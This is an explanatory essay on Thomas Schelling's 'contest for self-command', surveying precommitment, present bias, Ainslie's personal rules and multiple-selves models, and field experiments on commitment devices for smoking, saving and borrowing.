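# Schelling's contest for self-command: the person as rival selves

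## What Schelling meant by a contest for self-command

Thomas Schelling (1921–2016) was an American economist and Nobel laureate best known for his writing on bargaining and nuclear deterrence. He used "self-command" to mean managing one's own later behaviour when one expects to want something different at that time. Between 1978 and 1984 he wrote a series of essays on people who try to quit smoking, get up on time or keep to a diet. He argued that such people act as if two selves took turns in command, each using the tactics of negotiators and hostile states against the other.

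In *The intimate contest for self-command* (1980), Schelling gives an example from his own boyhood. He learned from a film about Admiral Byrd's Antarctic expedition that Byrd as a boy had gone outdoors in shirtsleeves to harden himself against the cold, so Schelling resolved to go to bed with one blanket too few. The boy who made that decision was warm. Another boy woke in the night, too cold to get up for the blanket, cursed the boy who had removed it and swore to put it back the next day. But at the next bedtime the warm boy was deciding again, still dreaming of Antarctica, and he left the blanket off, so the cold boy never got to do as he had sworn. As an adult, Schelling still could not say which of the two had been right.

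The same essay describes a smoker who grinds his cigarettes down the waste disposal, swearing never again to risk orphaning his children, and three hours later is looking for an open shop to buy more. It also describes people who put the alarm clock across the room so that they cannot turn it off without getting out of bed. Ignorance explains little of this behavior, since people who move the clock know what will happen at six in the morning and move it for that reason.

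### The definition, and what falls outside it

Schelling (1982) defined the contest precisely in *Ethics, Law, and the Exercise of Self-Command*, a pair of lectures at the University of Michigan. It concerns a decisive act about which a person's preferences when he acts differ from his preferences beforehand. If he could make a binding choice beforehand, he would choose differently from how he knows he will choose when the time comes. Schelling describes the earlier position as "I now prefer to frustrate my later preferences". His examples are dessert at dinner, a cigarette with coffee, a second glass of wine and the late film.

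The definition is narrower than the everyday idea of weak will. Both preferences must concern the same act, so a person who likes eggs at breakfast and fish at dinner does not count. The person must also foresee the reversal. A runner who stops because he finds that running ruins his knees does not count either, since he changed his mind on new information and had no reason to guard against the change beforehand. Finally, the person would overrule the later preference if he could; expecting to regret it is not enough. The earlier self is the person when planning the act, and the acting self is the same person when the time comes to act.

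Schelling distinguishes a contest for self-command from ordinary changes of mood. A man can be a warrior by day and a romantic at night without any conflict between the two. Someone who books a skiing holiday eight months ahead wants to satisfy next winter's tastes, as well as he can guess them. The holiday may compete for money with a week at the seaside now, but he accepts both tastes as legitimate. In a contest for self-command, a person rejects a wish he expects to have. For example, two hotel guests both know that they will want to watch the film on television tonight. One makes sure that there is a set in the room, while the other asks for a room without one and would pay extra to have the set disconnected. They differ only over whether tonight's wish ought to count.

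An economist would find the second guest the odd one. In the standard theory of choice, an extra option can do no harm because one is free to ignore it, so nobody should pay to lose it. The guest pays because he does not expect to ignore it. Schelling says that a person ordinarily behaves as though a manager stood above his passing moods and treated them evenly, but Schelling is interested in the cases where no such manager exists.

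Schelling said in 1980 that his subject was how a person copes with himself as he is. He set aside what most people mean by self-control, such as strength of character, moral fibre or religious conversion, as well as lessons on the harm that smoking does. To make the subject look less mysterious, he began with cases where nobody would ask what the person "really" wants. When a child with chicken pox scratches in its sleep, the parents tie mittens on its hands, and an adult with the same itch can tie mittens on his own. The adult treats his sleeping self as he would treat somebody else, and no one finds this strange. Schelling proposed taking the same attitude toward voluntary acts while awake, such as lighting a cigarette.

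### The vocabulary

Economists now describe the hotel guest and the smoker as having time-inconsistent preferences, meaning that their preferences about a future act predictably reverse as the time for it comes. Shefrin's (2025) handbook survey, *Changing Utility Functions and Two-System Economic Models*, calls this "dynamic inconsistency" and gives a simple example: a person puts off until tomorrow what he could do today, then puts it off again the next day.

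Present bias is one cause of such reversals. A person with present bias gives extra weight to whatever happens now. Suppose he plans on Monday to run before breakfast on Tuesday. On Monday, both the effort and the benefit of the run lie in the future, so neither gets extra weight and the run looks worthwhile. At six on Tuesday, the effort is in the present but the benefit is still in the future, so only the effort gets extra weight and he stays in bed. That evening, with the next run again in the future, he sincerely plans to run on Wednesday. Shefrin calls the weight on the present "excessive", which assumes that the planner is right, but present bias alone does not establish which judgement is mistaken. It also does not explain every case on Schelling's list. Panic on the high diving board, rage and drowsiness also reverse preferences, and Schelling doubted that a taste for the immediate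 was the best description of them.

Commitment, also called precommitment or self-binding, means deliberately removing or penalising one's own later options. Disconnecting the television removes an option, while putting the clock across the room only makes sleeping longer more of a nuisance. Such devices are useful only to a person who foresees the reversal, whom economists call sophisticated. A naive person has the same reversals but expects each time to stick to the plan.

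### Where the idea came from

Schelling first studied commitment as a way to gain an advantage over other people. He joined the Marshall Plan in 1948 and spent five years working on foreign aid in Europe and Washington, much of it in negotiation. Schelling (1956), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, then argued that the power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind oneself. Fontaine (2024), in *Commitment, Cold War, and the battles of the self*, a history of this side of his work, retells his example of a man haggling over a house. The house is worth $20,000 to the man, but he wants to pay no more than $16,000. The seller won't believe him if he merely says so. Suppose, though, that he makes an enforceable bet with a third party that he will forfeit $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Any higher price would then cost him over $21,000, which is more than the house is worth to him.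 He can win the bargain by showing the seller the bet.

In the same year another economist, Robert Strotz, arrived at commitment from the theory of saving. In *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, Strotz (1956) imagined a person who makes the best plan he can for spending a fixed stock of wealth over the years. He asked whether the person will follow the plan if he is free to reconsider it later, even if his needs and means turn out as he expected. In general he will not. He may abandon the plan when the weight he gives to a future pleasure depends on how far off it is. Champagne on 26 September matters to him as much in August as in March if he values it because that day is his birthday. But if its weight depends on how far off the day is, the weight will probably grow as the day approaches, and the old plan may no longer look best.

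The one exception, which Strotz called the harmony case, is a person who discounts all future dates at a constant rate. He weighs 1957 against 1958 the same way in 1956 and in 1957, so in 1957 he confirms what he decided the year before. Everyone else is in what Strotz called an "intertemporal tussle with himself". People who don't notice this conflict become spendthrifts, while those who do can precommit, or give up the ideal plan and choose the best one their later selves will carry out.

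Strotz thought that commitment of this kind was common and that people would even pay for it. Laibson (1997) quoted this remark when economists returned to the subject four decades later. Strotz's examples, as Shefrin reports them, include Christmas savings clubs that pay poor interest and academics who have their salary paid over twelve months instead of nine. Schelling also used the Christmas clubs, and both men opened their essays with lines from the *Odyssey*. They chose different passages from the story in which Odysseus has his sailors tie him to the mast before they pass the Sirens.

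Strotz and Schelling still picture the person differently. In Strotz's model, the underlying tastes can stay fixed while the point in time from which the person judges moves forward, never to return. Schelling's selves come back. The warm boy returns every bedtime, and the smoker who destroyed his cigarettes will be there again tomorrow, disgusted. This makes Schelling's version look more like a lasting rivalry, and the selves' return affects whether they could ever reach an agreement.

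Schelling noticed the connection with his own theory early. Fontaine finds it in papers Schelling wrote in 1958 for the RAND Corporation, a research institute that advised the US military, which mention people who deliberately leave their cigarettes behind when they go on holiday deep in the wilds. Schelling credited two game theorists, Luce and Raiffa, with pointing out that a dieter who distrusts himself can use a tactic meant for opponents. For years he mentioned the idea only in passing. In 1975 the psychologist George Ainslie, who had run experiments on impulse control in pigeons, published a long review of research on impulsiveness. He cited Strotz and observed that the case for treating self-control as a person's bargaining with himself resembled what Schelling had written about bargaining between people. Schelling later called the review the richest and most comprehensive treatment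 of the subject he had found.

Schelling's work on a committee turned his asides into a programme. In August 1976 the National Academy of Sciences invited him to join its Committee on Substance Abuse and Habitual Behavior, where he served until 1982 with psychiatrists, pharmacologists, psychologists and sociologists who studied heroin, alcohol, tobacco and overeating. He was a smoker himself and kept trying to quit. According to Fontaine, he spent several years trying to persuade the other members that people can use commitment to govern their own conduct. When a working group presented a paper on how friends and custom restrain drug use, Schelling objected that it left out people who use a substance and wish they could quit. The psychologists tended to associate talk of two selves with psychotic disorder, and the sociologists found social interaction a more compelling idea.

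In December 1977 Schelling gave the American Economic Association a talk on willpower and overeating, and an extended version appeared the following May as *Egonomics, or the art of self-management* (Schelling, 1978). It describes a person as two people in "a continual contest for control", one who wants clean lungs and one who adores tobacco. The "straight" one is in command most of the time, but the wayward one can spoil the plan by taking control only occasionally. The 1980 essay, which began as a symposium paper in Houston in January 1979, explains that "egonomics" joins the Latin *ego* to the Greek *nomos*, managing, and names an art or science of self-management. In that essay Schelling was also less sure which of the two is the straight one. Giving one's overcoat to a shivering stranger is a loss of control too, and he did not find it easy to condemn.

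The Michigan lectures of March 1982, published in 1983, added the definition and moved on to ethics and law. In May 1984 the *American Economic Review* published "Self-Command in Practice, in Policy, and in a Theory of Rational Choice", whose title presents the problem to economists as one about their own theory. RePEc's *Thomas C. Schelling*, an online index of his papers, lists one more on the subject, "Enforcing Rules on Oneself", from autumn 1985.

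Schelling had been close to American strategic policy until 1970, when he led a group of Harvard professors to Washington to tell Henry Kissinger that they had lost confidence in the White House over the invasion of Cambodia. Fontaine argues that when Schelling then turned to private life, he reproduced the logic of military conflict inside the individual, and that the result was a "militarized self" that has to keep restricting its own choices to be safe. Schelling's language gives this some support. In the 1980 essay he compares a limit of zero cigarettes to a complete ban on nuclear weapons on the battlefield, because both are easier to enforce than a ration.

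The claim seems too strong as an account of the idea's origin, partly on Fontaine's own evidence. The 1956 essay grew out of aid talks between allies, and Strotz and Ainslie arrived at self-binding without drawing on nuclear strategy. Schelling compares the managing self to parents, teachers, missionaries and guides, who are in charge of someone and wish him well. The tactic also works differently, because a commitment against a rival state is useless unless the rival believes in it, while an alarm clock across the room works without the sleeper having to believe anything.

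### How literally he meant "two selves"

In 1980 Schelling said that he intended nothing "mysterious or philosophically profound" and did not need to ask what a self is. People behave as if each were two people, and treating them that way makes their tactics easier to understand. But in the same essay he wondered whether a brain as complicated as ours might be able to represent more than one person.

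Schelling developed the idea further in his lectures two years later. He again begins by saying he would rather not commit himself on whether there really are two selves, or two centres of value, competing for control. Further on, he imagines a reversible lobotomy that would make one body alternate between two personalities, and suggests that ordinary changes in body chemistry may do something similar on a smaller scale. When pressed, he writes, he insists only on the "as if", but the more he reflects, the more he wonders whether there is "any reason for excluding the literal possibility". He offers no evidence for the literal reading beyond these thought experiments, so the fairest reading is that he left the possibility open.

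Most of what Schelling says still holds on the cautious reading. The 1982 definition mentions a person, an act and two dates, and doesn't require a second self. His further claim that the selves are engaged in "a strategic game" assumes more, because a game needs players, and his are never present at the same time.

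## Whether a person's selves can bargain with each other

Schelling's case for treating the selves as players in a game starts with the even-handed manager who ordinarily stands above a person's moods. In the Michigan lectures he calls this manager a "timeless superself". Someone with a superself may want different things at breakfast and at midnight, but he is still one chooser, and economic theory can treat him as one.

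In a contest for self-command, there is no superself to weigh one self's wishes against another's. The person is a series of temporary selves, each in command part of the time, and at least some of them care strongly about what happens while another is in command. The self that worries about a smoker's lungs wants him never to smoke, even when the self that craves nicotine is in command. Schelling concludes that such a person resembles a small committee more than the textbook consumer. Many economists had already learned, largely from Kenneth Arrow, not to expect a group to choose as consistently as a rational individual, and Schelling argues that some individuals, for some decisions, are like groups in this respect.

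Schelling therefore did not expect the selves' choices to be transitive or stable over short periods. (Choices are transitive if someone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C.) He had given an example in 1980, in which a man tells himself that he may sleep late only if he gives up watching baseball that day. Schelling tried the scheme and found that it could work. This is odd because a man too weak to get out of bed must be strong enough, hours later, to leave the television off, although he minds missing baseball more than getting up. Schelling described the man as three people. A cannot get up, but B can do without baseball because C set the rule earlier. Schelling thought a decision theorist would call this "intransitive", and he did not explain why B obeys C.

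Selves who cannot make enforceable agreements also miss opportunities. A man who keeps no liquor in the house has none to offer his guests. Both of his selves might prefer to keep a bottle for visitors, but the earlier self expects the acting self to finish it. An enforceable agreement to save the liquor for guests would let him keep the bottle.

Schelling doubted that a person's selves could strike a bargain, because they have no agreed way of weighting their wishes, have no internal mediator and are never present together. He called such negotiation "not impossible, perhaps, but hard". In a footnote he imagined that, in the perhaps rare cases where both selves plan ahead, each would hire an attorney, and the attorneys would meet, agree on terms and enforce them. He admitted that the arrangement has no legal standing and that enforcement might fail even if it had. Attorneys could let the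 selves negotiate without meeting, as companies do every day, but the agreement would be of little use if whichever self was in command could ignore it.

### The rival account: one scale of value

Many economists describe the same conflict without rival sets of values. In their account a person measures everything on one scale, and his judgement shifts only because the present moves. The usual formula for present bias is

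value today = *u*₀ + *β*(*u*₁ + *u*₂ + *u*₃ + …)

where *u*₀ is today's satisfaction, *u*₁ is tomorrow's, and so on. The number *β* is less than 1 and marks down everything that is not happening now. (The full formula also includes ordinary discounting for each further day, which matters little over short periods.)

Laibson (2018), in *Private Paternalism, the Commitment Puzzle, and Model-Free Equilibrium*, illustrates the formula with a worker who chooses how hard to work. An effort of *e* lowers his utility by *e*²/2 today and raises it by *e* tomorrow. Laibson does not give *β* a value; suppose it is 0.6. When the day arrives, the worker counts the loss in full but multiplies the gain by 0.6, so he maximizes −*e*²/2 + 0.6*e* by choosing an effort of 0.6. The day before, both the loss and the gain lay in the future and *β* reduced them equally, so he wanted an effort of 1.

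| | Value of effort 1 | Value of effort 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier self | 0.30 | 0.252 |
| Acting self | 0.10 | 0.18 |

The two selves rank the options in opposite orders, although they have the same tastes and the same information.

Schelling had objected in 1980 to explaining the contest by discount rates. He thought the idea might suit a person who lives as if there were no tomorrow. But a man who abandons his resolve tonight knows that he will feel remorse and disgust in the morning. To disregard feelings so near, he would have to discount them at 100 percent an hour or a minute, "compounding to an annual rate too large for my calculator". Schelling thought such a man was looking away from the future. He was also suspicious of the planner. Someone who resolves to run three miles before breakfast may have a long view of his health, or he may have forgotten how unpleasant it is to spend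 half an hour gasping for breath.

Schelling's calculator argument works against a constant hourly discount rate, but not against present bias. With *β* at 0.6, tomorrow and next year are each discounted by 40 percent once, without compounding. His other doubts are harder to answer. The same *β* could fit a man who refuses to think about tomorrow and a man who thinks about it clearly but cares less about it. The effort example also assumes that the earlier self knows exactly how much the work will hurt, so it cannot account for the runner's bad memory.

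### Bargaining by precedent

The single-scale account does show what the selves could gain from an agreement. Each day's worker would like to work at 0.6 himself and have all his successors work at 1. If they all reason this way, they all work at 0.6. Compared with that, a general agreement to work at 1 leaves today's worker 0.08 worse off for today (0.10 instead of 0.18) but 0.048 better off for each later day (0.30 instead of 0.252).

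Game theorists call this kind of situation a prisoner's dilemma. Each party does better by defecting whatever the others do, but all would be better off if nobody defected. When the same parties meet repeatedly, they can sometimes cooperate without a mediator or a court, because defecting now endangers later cooperation. George Ainslie, whose 1975 review Schelling admired, argues that a person's successive selves can do the same. They never meet, but each can treat its own choice as a precedent. In *Pure Hyperbolic Discount Curves Predict “Eyes Open” Self-Control*, Ainslie (2012) compares this to nations avoiding the use of even one nuclear weapon for fear of starting a general nuclear war.

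Suppose that today's choice of effort also settles the choice for *N* later days. To today's worker, effort 1 is then worth 0.10 + 0.30*N*, and effort 0.6 is worth 0.18 + 0.252*N*. Effort 1 is worth more when 0.048*N* exceeds 0.08, which first happens at *N* = 2, where the totals are 0.70 and 0.684. The worker is as biased toward the present as before, but the gains on later days are now large enough to outweigh the bias.

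The worker would do better still by taking it easy today and working at 1 from tomorrow, which is worth 0.78 when *N* is 2. Smokers reason the same way when they allow themselves one last cigarette. Ainslie's answer is the personal rule, under which a person treats one lapse as evidence that more will follow. A worker who makes an exception today will have the same excuse tomorrow, so he has little reason to expect that he will work at 1 then and get the 0.78. In Ainslie's example, one drink would damage a recovering alcoholic's confidence that she will stay sober, and without that confidence she has little reason not to get drunk tonight.

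This also suggests why B obeys C in Schelling's baseball scheme. If B watches the game after sleeping late, the threat will not get anyone out of bed the next morning. According to Fontaine, the central question of Schelling's 1956 essay on bargaining is how to make someone else believe something. A person with a personal rule must instead make himself believe something, and his main evidence is his own conduct.

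Personal rules have weaknesses that follow from how they work. If a lapse does harm only as a precedent, a tempted person will look for a reason not to count it as one. An alcoholic makes an exception for New Year's Eve, then for her birthday, then for Saturdays. This is why rules with clear boundaries are easier to keep. Someone who keeps failing in one setting may write it off ("I have to smoke after a meal") so that the failures do not discredit his rule elsewhere. Someone very afraid of lapses may become rigid and count even approaching a temptation as a failure.

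The arithmetic above is only an illustration, because Ainslie rejects the *β* formula. He prefers true hyperbolic discounting, in which a reward's value is its size divided by 1 + *k* × delay, where *k* measures impatience. Value then falls steeply at first and very slowly later. One of his reasons is that preferences reverse even when neither reward is immediate. Some people chose $50 after a year over $100 after three, but many of them switched to the $100 when both payments were delayed by another three years. The *β* formula cannot explain this switch, because it applies the same *β* to all four payments.

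Ainslie's other reason concerns precedents. Suppose a reward is worth 10 when immediate and 1 at a delay of ten days, and four such rewards arrive ten days apart. Ten days before the first, the series is worth 1.11 if value falls by a constant proportion each day, and 2.15 under the hyperbolic formula. With ten rewards, it is worth 1.11 and 3.08. So a steep discounter gains almost nothing by bundling his choices unless his discounting is hyperbolic. Ainslie grants that a present-biased person could also treat choices as test cases if he already discounted the distant future lightly. The worker in the example does this, with no discounting beyond *β*. But Ainslie objects that people have to learn such patience, and that a theory of self-control should explain how they do.

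### What the experiments show

Kris Kirby and Barbarose Guastello, whose work Ainslie reports, offered students a choice between a smaller sum of money soon and a larger one later, five times. Some students chose afresh each time. Others made one choice that fixed all five, and far more of them took the larger, later sums. A third group chose afresh each time, but the experimenters told them that the present choice was "the best indication of how you will choose every time". This group's patience fell between that of the other two. The same pattern appeared with slices of pizza.

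Ainslie and John Monterosso then ran a similar test on eight rats, with sugar water as the reward. All of them tolerated more delay when one choice settled three trials. This rules out culture as the source of the bundling effect, but it is not evidence of personal rules, because a person can break a rule at any time and the rats, like the second group of students, could not go back on their choice. Only the third group's choices bear on precedent, and those students may have taken the remark as a hint about how they ought to choose. In a later experiment that Ainslie describes, the same suggestion made smokers more patient but not non-smokers.

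Ainslie and Monterosso, in *Will as Intertemporal Bargaining*, concede that controlled experiments probably cannot test this bargaining directly, so they rely partly on a thought experiment. An angel tells a smoker who is trying to quit that he will smoke a pack a day from tomorrow, whatever he does tonight. Refusing tonight's cigarette then seems pointless. If the angel instead tells him that he will never smoke again after today, tonight's cigarette seems harmless. Abstaining is worth the effort only while his future is in doubt, so they conclude that tonight's choice matters as a precedent.

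### Bargaining or self-prediction

A critic can accept the story of the angel and still deny that anyone is bargaining. The smoker cares about tonight's cigarette because he learns something about himself from whether he smokes it. A single person who forecasts his own behavior can reason this way, so the critic sees no need to add a competition between momentary selves or interests.

The comparison with bargaining also fails in an important respect, because a nation that breaks an agreement has to fear retaliation from the others, while a later self can do nothing to an earlier one, which has gone. Elster (1985), in *Weakness of Will and the Free-Rider Problem*, notes that when retaliation is impossible in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, nobody has a reason to cooperate in a round known to be the last. Since behavior in that round is already settled, nobody has a reason to cooperate in the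 round before it, and so on back to the first. A lifetime of daily selves also involves a great many parties, and Elster thought the known conditions for cooperation among many parties were so demanding that it would hardly arise except by accident.

Ainslie accepts that later selves do not retaliate, and he and Monterosso had already said that the terms of the dilemma need modifying for this reason. In their version, a later self that sees a lapse loses faith in the rule and gives in for its own short-term benefit. It does not intend to punish anyone, but the prospect of this deters the earlier self as a punishment would. This is a reasonable answer to the objection about retaliation. The argument from the last round also has less force in daily life, where people seldom know which temptation will be their last.

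Ainslie's account is a weaker answer to the main objection, because every step describes a person predicting his own behavior and responding to the prediction. The word "bargaining" adds the point that the interests really do conflict, since today's worker would make an exception if it had no consequences. But no self makes an offer that another can refuse. Unlike Schelling, Ainslie holds that the long-range and short-range interests are both active at the moment of choice and do not take turns in command. That removes the problem of parties who never meet, but it makes them look much less like selves and more like one person's competing motives. Precedent seems to be a real means of self-control that does not depend on there being two negotiators.

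### Putting a referee back

Other theorists include the superself that Schelling did not find. He knew of two early attempts, by Gordon Winston and Howard Margolis, and was not sure whether he saw the problem differently from them or only used a different method. In the best-known model of this kind, which Richard Thaler and Hersh Shefrin published in 1981, a farsighted planner sets policy but depends on a shortsighted doer to carry it out.

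Liu, Friedman and Weidenholzer (2025), in *Allocation among multiple selves*, model a person as an impulsive self called Hot, a cooler self called Cold, and an Ego that cares only about how satisfied the other two are. Ego divides a budget between Hot and Cold, and each spends its share on a temptation, such as chocolate, or on ordinary goods. Because they share one body, both enjoy whatever either of them buys.

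In their worked example, Hot would spend 70 percent of the budget on the temptation if it controlled all the money, and Cold would spend 40 percent. Ego gives each self a share too small to bring about the split it prefers, so Hot spends its whole share on the temptation and Cold spends its whole share on ordinary goods. Total spending on the temptation ends up between 40 and 70 percent. The result resembles a compromise, and for a suitable division of the budget it matches what a standard theory of bargaining would predict if Hot and Cold could negotiate.

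The model needs a referee, the Ego, whose power is limited. Liu and colleagues point out that an Ego with its own views about consumption and full power to act on them would be an ordinary single chooser. Even with a limited Ego, the model avoids much of Schelling's problem, because it gives the Ego fixed weights for Hot's and Cold's satisfaction, and Schelling claimed that no agreed weights exist. The model also covers only a single occasion, and Liu and colleagues leave the person who struggles over time to quit smoking to future work. The model describes what a referee would do, but it gives no reason to think that the smoker at his waste disposal has one.

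Ainslie objects more generally to models that divide a person into a planner and a doer, because the same motive can belong to both. A man who wants revenge on a rival is the reckless doer from the standpoint of his long-term friendships, but he is also a planner, because he must keep his temper long enough for the revenge to succeed.

### One agent with a resolution

The philosophers Michael Bratman and Richard Holton explain how a person can keep to a plan without dividing him into separate selves. For Bratman, an intention is a settled plan that a person does not reopen without good reason. Holton describes a resolution as an intention formed to withstand desires the person expects to have later. The smoker who resolves on Sunday to quit is the same agent who craves a cigarette on Monday. His resolution works if it keeps him from reconsidering whether to smoke. The worker in the effort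 example would start at effort 1 because that was the plan, without comparing 0.10 with 0.18.

This fits much of ordinary experience. Ainslie mentions Orthodox Jewish smokers who never smoke on the Sabbath and say that abstaining then takes little effort, though they smoke on other days. He uses the case to argue that self-control need not use up an inner resource. But the case fits the idea of a resolution equally well, since these smokers don't consider whether to smoke on the Sabbath.

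Ainslie objects that people also keep resolutions after they have reopened the question. He quotes William James, for whom an effort of will requires that both alternatives be "steadily held in view". A refusal to reconsider cannot explain how someone looks at a cigarette, reconsiders and still declines it. Such a refusal is also hard to keep up when a temptation lasts for hours or days. A person who has begun to reconsider needs a reason to resist the temptation that still counts at that moment, and the value of the current choice as a precedent can provide one. Edward McClennen, another philosopher who had explained resolve by the refusal to reconsider, later moved toward a bargaining account of this kind.

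## How people bind their later selves, and whether it works

A personal rule has to hold at the moment when a person most wants to break it. Most of the tactics in Schelling's 1980 essay take effect before that moment. The earlier self, while in command, changes what the later self will be able to do, or the penalty for doing it.

### Tactics against a later self

The most drastic tactic is to remove the option. Schelling had heard of a company dining room where people telephoned their lunch orders at 9:30, soon after breakfast, and could get nothing else at noon. Some people have their jaws wired shut to keep from overeating. Someone who shouldn't drive tonight can throw the car key into the dark, where they won't find it before morning.

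A person can also leave the option open but raise the stakes of giving in. This is how Schelling explained the appeal of New Year's resolutions. Someone who fails in January has spoiled the whole year, and he can add to the shame of giving up by telling his family and his carpool about the plan weeks ahead. Schelling thought that ideally the law would enforce such vows too. A fixed date also settles when to begin. Without one, a man who plans to start getting up an hour early on an ordinary Thursday can easily decide, when the alarm rings, that the weekend would be a better time to start.

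People can hand control to someone else by asking a friend to police their calories or cigarettes, or by staying where others would see a lapse. Schelling compared this to parole, where someone who must phone in every three hours could run away but knows he would be caught. Giving up control can also be a relief. Schelling suspected that the worst part of abstaining was having to decide again and again. Ben Hur, the galley slave, did not have to make himself keep rowing, because a man with a whip made him. Drug therapists reported that addicts past the acute stage of withdrawal felt better just knowing that no drugs were available.

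When nobody else is watching, a rule needs a clear boundary. Schelling once allowed himself tobacco only after the evening meal. The rule worked well, but it led to "tortured reasoning" on Thanksgiving afternoon, and again when he flew west across the Atlantic and the afternoon grew longer. After skiing he ate a lot of token sandwiches so that he could smoke on the drive home. A total ban avoids these problems because it doesn't depend on what counts as an evening meal. It also makes gradual exceptions harder, since the first cigarette is plainly a breach, while a sixth looks much like a fifth. Schelling called such gradual exceptions salami tactics, a term from diplomacy for an opponent's series of gains that are each too small to fight over.

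Some people set themselves a rule that applies earlier, before the temptation becomes strong. Smokers who are trying to quit sometimes also give up alcohol for a while, because a few glasses of wine make an after-dinner cigarette easier to justify.

One of Schelling's tactics is delay. He imagined a device that inflicts pain as soon as it detects nicotine in his blood, but which he can switch off at three hours' notice. If he craves a cigarette and throws the switch, he can still reset the timer to three hours if his resolve returns before the time is up. The self that wants to smoke can usually ruin a plan to quit by taking control for a minute, but here it has to stay in control for three hours, while the self that wants to quit needs only a minute to reset the timer.

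Schelling found that the tactic could also work without a device. Some people let themselves smoke whenever they like, provided they give notice a set number of hours ahead, such as three. Knowing that a cigarette is never further away than that keeps them from panicking. They seldom give notice, and when they do, they almost always withdraw it before the time is up. Schelling admitted he could not explain why they keep to the waiting period.

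Phone software now uses a much shorter delay. *Before You Scroll Again* (2026) describes a field experiment with One Sec, an app that makes users wait briefly before another app opens and lets them turn back. Among 280 participants, openings of the chosen apps fell by 57 percent over six weeks. That is a large effect for such a weak barrier, but it doesn't show how long people stayed in the apps they opened. Stricter tools that lock users out altogether work better than notifications, but users often find them frustrating. *SwitchTube* (2026) treats finding the right level of strictness as a universal problem for such tools, since a lock that is too easy to override may not bind anyone.

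### How much time there is to act

Which tactics can work depends partly on what Schelling called "onset time", the time between the temptation and the act. It is a few seconds for scratching, seconds or minutes for smoking (depending on where the nearest cigarette is), and sometimes hours for drinking. A friend's advice or a three-hour rule can't stop someone who is already scratching, so only precautions taken beforehand, such as wearing mittens, are useful. But people can often lengthen the onset time. A smoker who keeps no cigarettes at home has to walk to a shop, and on the way he may change his mind or meet someone who talks him out of it.

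It also matters whether the aim is to abstain or to persevere. A runner who quits after a mile and a half can start again a few minutes later and lose very little. A smoker cannot undo having smoked a cigarette, so he needs protection against even a brief change of mind. People with a long task ahead, by contrast, put it off because no particular moment seems decisive. Schelling noticed that they welcome, and even plead for, deadlines a moderate distance away, because these look harmless. The same neglect of the future that makes them delay also makes them willing to accept a deadline.

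### Threatening and deceiving oneself

In the baseball scheme, a man threatens to make himself miss the day's game if he sleeps late. If the threat works, he gets up on time and doesn't have to miss the game. Schelling said it works only if missing the game is bad enough to get him out of bed and he believes, while still in bed, that he will later carry out the punishment.

The man's threat to miss the game if he doesn't get up looks intransitive if he has one fixed supply of fortitude. Missing the game would take even more fortitude than getting up, which is already beyond him, so the threat would be empty. The puzzle disappears if his fortitude varies with the hour. On the sofa at three, he can bear a loss that he could not bear in bed at six, so the threat is credible and can get him up.

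People can bluff when they threaten others, but deceit is nearly useless against oneself. A smoker can hide his cigarettes, but he can't easily forget where he put them, especially if he must be able to find them again at a permitted time. Doctors told Schelling that patients quit more reliably, and far more comfortably, when told they had to stop at once than when given any choice. Anyone who wants to quit should therefore wish to be told that his next cigarette will kill him. His doctor could tell him this falsely, but the smoker can't make himself believe it, and he won't believe the doctor either if he has asked for the lie.

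If a threat against oneself fails, the same person suffers both the lapse and the punishment. Someone who has called his New Year's resolution the ultimate test of his worth will feel worse for failing in January than he would have in April. Schelling saw a dilemma in this, because people may need confidence to succeed, but confidence also leads them to stake more on an attempt that may fail.

### When nobody asks to be bound

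The newest large trial suggests that people who refuse a commitment may need it as much as those who accept. *Structured Payment in Pawnshop Borrowing* (DiTraglia, McIntosh and colleagues, 2026) studied about 4,500 customers of a pawn lender in Mexico City. Under the usual contract, a borrower leaves gold as security and repays whenever he likes before the loan is due. If he fails to repay in full, he loses the gold and whatever he has already paid. About 44 percent of the lender's loans end this way. The researchers randomly assigned some customers to this contract and others to three monthly instalments, with a 2 percent fee on any late instalment. A third group could choose either contract.

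Only 11 percent of the customers who had a choice took the instalments. But compulsory instalments lowered the default rate by 7.7 percentage points and the cost of borrowing by 19 percent. Comparing the compulsory group with the choice group also isolates the effect on people who would have refused instalments, because only their payment terms differed between the groups. Their costs fell by an average of 192 pesos, slightly more than the average for all borrowers. DiTraglia and colleagues also looked for refusers whom the instalments would have made worse off, and estimated that they were only 1 percent of borrowers.

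Borrowers put their chance of recovering their gold at 92 percent on average, so many of them probably saw no danger of losing it. They may have been naive in the economists' sense, or just overconfident about their income. DiTraglia and colleagues could not tell which, because neither measured overconfidence nor measured present bias predicted who chose the instalments. The late fee was also small, and it may have worked partly as a reminder.

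Enforcement seems to matter more than planning. In *Effects of a Behavioural Commitment Scheme on Study Regularity* (2026), a smaller study of an online learning platform, learners could enter only if they had a current booking for a study session, and the software checked whether they kept it. The scheme succeeded, whereas an earlier randomized trial that asked students to schedule their work without enforcing it found no effect. The comparison is suggestive at best, because the settings differed and the newer study was not randomized.

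### When people sign up

Most of the field evidence concerns commitment contracts, under which the signer loses money or options if he misses a stated goal and gains nothing extra if he meets it. Giné, Karlan and Zinman (2010) tested one on the Philippine island of Mindanao. They recruited 2,000 smokers in the street, and a local bank offered 781 of them, chosen at random, a no-interest account. The smoker deposited what he would have spent on cigarettes and could withdraw nothing for six months. He got his money back if he then passed a urine test for nicotine; otherwise, the bank gave it to charity.

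Eighty-three people, or 11 percent, signed and staked about 550 pesos on average, roughly a fifth of a month's income. A year after the offer, the bank gave everyone it could find a surprise test with no money at stake. Smokers who had received the offer were 3.4 to 5.7 percentage points more likely to pass than the control group, where 9 to 15 percent had quit, depending on how one counts the people who were not tested. But two-thirds of the signers had failed the six-month test and lost their deposits.

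The contract itself may explain only part of the effect. In the largest of the three recruitment rounds, the bank offered it to 515 smokers. If everyone without a test result counts as a smoker, 11.5 percent of them had quit after a year, against 8.5 percent of the control group. That is about fifteen more people than the control group's rate would predict, but only nine of those who passed the test had signed the contract. Giné and colleagues suggest that merely hearing about the contract may have made quitting seem more feasible. Chance could also explain a difference of this size in a single round. Most signers also received weekly visits from a deposit collector, and J-PAL's summary of the trial, *CARES Commitment Savings for Smoking Cessation in the Philippines*, notes that nobody knows how much of the effect came from the visits and how much from the money.

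*When Commitment Fails* (John, 2018) studied people who sign a commitment and then fail to keep it. The 913 participants, from low-income areas of the Philippines, all drew up a savings plan. A randomly chosen half were then offered an account that required regular deposits, with a penalty for default that they set themselves, and 27 percent of them accepted. By their goal date, those offered the account had saved an average of 429 pesos more than the control group, which averaged 27 pesos.

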